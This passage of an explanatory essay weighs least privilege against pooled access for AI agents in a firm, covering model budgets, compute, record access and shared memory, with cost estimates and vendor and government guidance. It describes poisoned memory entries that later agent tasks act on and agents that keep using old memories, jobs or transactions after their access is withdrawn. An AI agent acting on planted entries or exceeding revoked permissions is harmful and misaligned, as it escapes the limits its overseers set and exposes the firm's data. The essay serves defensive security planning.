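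One exposed task can make pooling do more harm than good for all the others. The rule of two, which limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, is one way to decide which tasks to keep out of the pool.

### Narrow or broad access to begin with

The firm won't know most of these probabilities when it first deploys an agent, so it needs a starting point. Microsoft recommends least privilege by default, which means giving the agent "the smallest permission set required for the current task". In its view, an agent shouldn't get broad access just because it might need a tool. Official guidance in Singapore and China also recommends least privilege for agents.

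Least privilege for every task used to be impractical because nobody could reset an employee's access for each piece of work, so companies gave staff permissions by role. Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions as it assigns the work.

Narrow access also costs money when it interrupts tasks. With about six interrupted tasks a day, Noyan's own system would cost more than it saved if each interruption cost the firm about $200 or more, even if the system prevented all $1,185 of added expected loss.

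Anthropic gives more weight to the benefits lost by not deploying agents. It argues that as agents take on work that once required a person or a team, these losses grow large enough to strongly favour adoption, provided that the products can be made safe. It therefore concentrates on capping the damage an agent can do. It still held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage, or blast radius, too great.

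Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when customers deploy more of them, but its practical advice is close to Microsoft's. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, recommends granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Microsoft warning about access that a team grants for convenience and never removes, and Anthropic warning about useful work that never gets done.

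OpenAI's guide for businesses recommends starting close to Microsoft's position and allows a gradual move towards Anthropic's. It advises limiting an agent to its task at first, then considering wider access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. It also recommends temporary access over permanent access, and an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

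Gathering that evidence could take months. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or 120 working days at 25 tasks a day. Changing the model even once could make the record out of date. A clean record is also weak evidence that the agents can resist attacks if nobody attacked during those months, so the firm would have to test them with planted attacks.

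The six cyber agencies are the most cautious. According to TechInformed, their guidance tells organisations to avoid broad or unrestricted access and to begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, if a firm stops producing a weekly report that nobody reads, it doesn't have to choose between isolation and pooling for that task.

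Least privilege is the better default for the firm because access that is too broad may go unnoticed until something fails, and some failures are irreversible. Access that is too narrow stops a task, so someone notices the same day. But the firm should depart from this default when it can measure a benefit from sharing and cap the loss.

### A separate decision for each resource

The rule can lead to different choices for different resources in the same firm. In the table below, each task has a 0.1% chance of failure, failures are independent, and a failure reaches everything in the pool. The last row differs because a bad entry in memory can affect later days.

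| Shared resource | At stake in each task | Average share lost for good | Value that pooling must add each day | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for model calls | $48 | 100% | $28 | $1,200 |
| Compute | $20 of delay | 100% | $12 | $500 |
| Read access to supplier details | $20 | 100% | $12 | $500 |
| Read access to customer records | $2,000 | 100% | $1,185 | $50,000 |
| Write access to live records, with tested backups | $2,000 | 10% | $119 | $50,000, if the backups fail |
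| Memory, with a bad entry that lasts ten days | $2,000 | 100% | About $2,500 | $500,000 |

**Money.** The firm should pool its budget for model calls. If it divided $1,200 into 25 equal shares of $48, about a third of the tasks would run out of money. Even if finishing each of those tasks were worth only $10, pooling would add about $86 a day, three times the amount needed to justify it. That advantage would disappear if about 0.3% of tasks used up the whole budget, which is a good reason to cap each task's spending. The firm shouldn't pool access to its bank account, because even a small payment can commit it to a contract.

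Sharing compute is also a good choice, except for tasks that handle confidential data. Those tasks belong in the row for customer records, and sharing machines is unlikely to save enough to be worth $1,185 a day.

Agents cannot do some work without broad read access. Jarmak describes software changes that begin in one repository, depend on an interface in a second, follow a data format set in a third and require an update in a fourth. The main difficulty in such work is finding the right code, so an agent that can see only one repository may fail before it writes anything.

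Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change a live system. That is good advice for supplier details, but read access to customer records can be more dangerous than write access, because a leak can't be undone. A firm could share supplier details with every agent and open customer records only to the task that needs them. An agent looking for suspicious patterns across departments could have wider read access, as long as it can't send anything out of the firm.

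**Write access.** Few tasks need to change what belongs to another task, so pooling write access adds little value even when backups keep the expected loss low. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and for fixing what the agent finds, with an extra approval for deletions, exports and permission changes. The firm can share write access to a test system, because resetting the system is enough to undo a mistake.

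Agents that share access should still have separate credentials. Microsoft warns that when several agents share a secret, it is hard to tell which one did what, and revoking access is slow and incomplete. If five agents read the same supplier file with five different keys, the firm can cut off one agent and leave the other four working.

A bad entry in shared memory can do more damage than any other failure in the table because it keeps affecting tasks until someone finds it. If no one found it for ten days, 250 tasks could read it. If 20% of them acted on it, as happened with two of the memory systems in the *MemoryDojo* tests, 50 tasks would fail and the firm would lose $100,000. With a 2.5% chance each day that one of the 25 tasks creates such an entry, the added expected loss is about $2,500 a day. If the firm found bad entries within a day, the added expected loss would be about $250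 a day.

The 20% rate came from tests with almost nothing else in memory. At the 5% rate seen in fuller memories, the ten-day figure would be about $625. Even so, the firm should keep memories separate by default and share only entries that someone has checked. OpenAI similarly recommends isolating and reviewing any context that persists between tasks.

The firm also has to update an agent's memory when it changes the agent's access. *CoSec* (2026) classifies 795 security failures that occurred after the limits on an agent's access changed. In the most common kind, which made up 29.9% of the failures, the agent carried on with earlier memories, jobs or transactions as though nothing had changed. If the firm withdraws an agent's right to read customer records, it should also delete any notes the agent took from them and cancel any jobs that depend on them.
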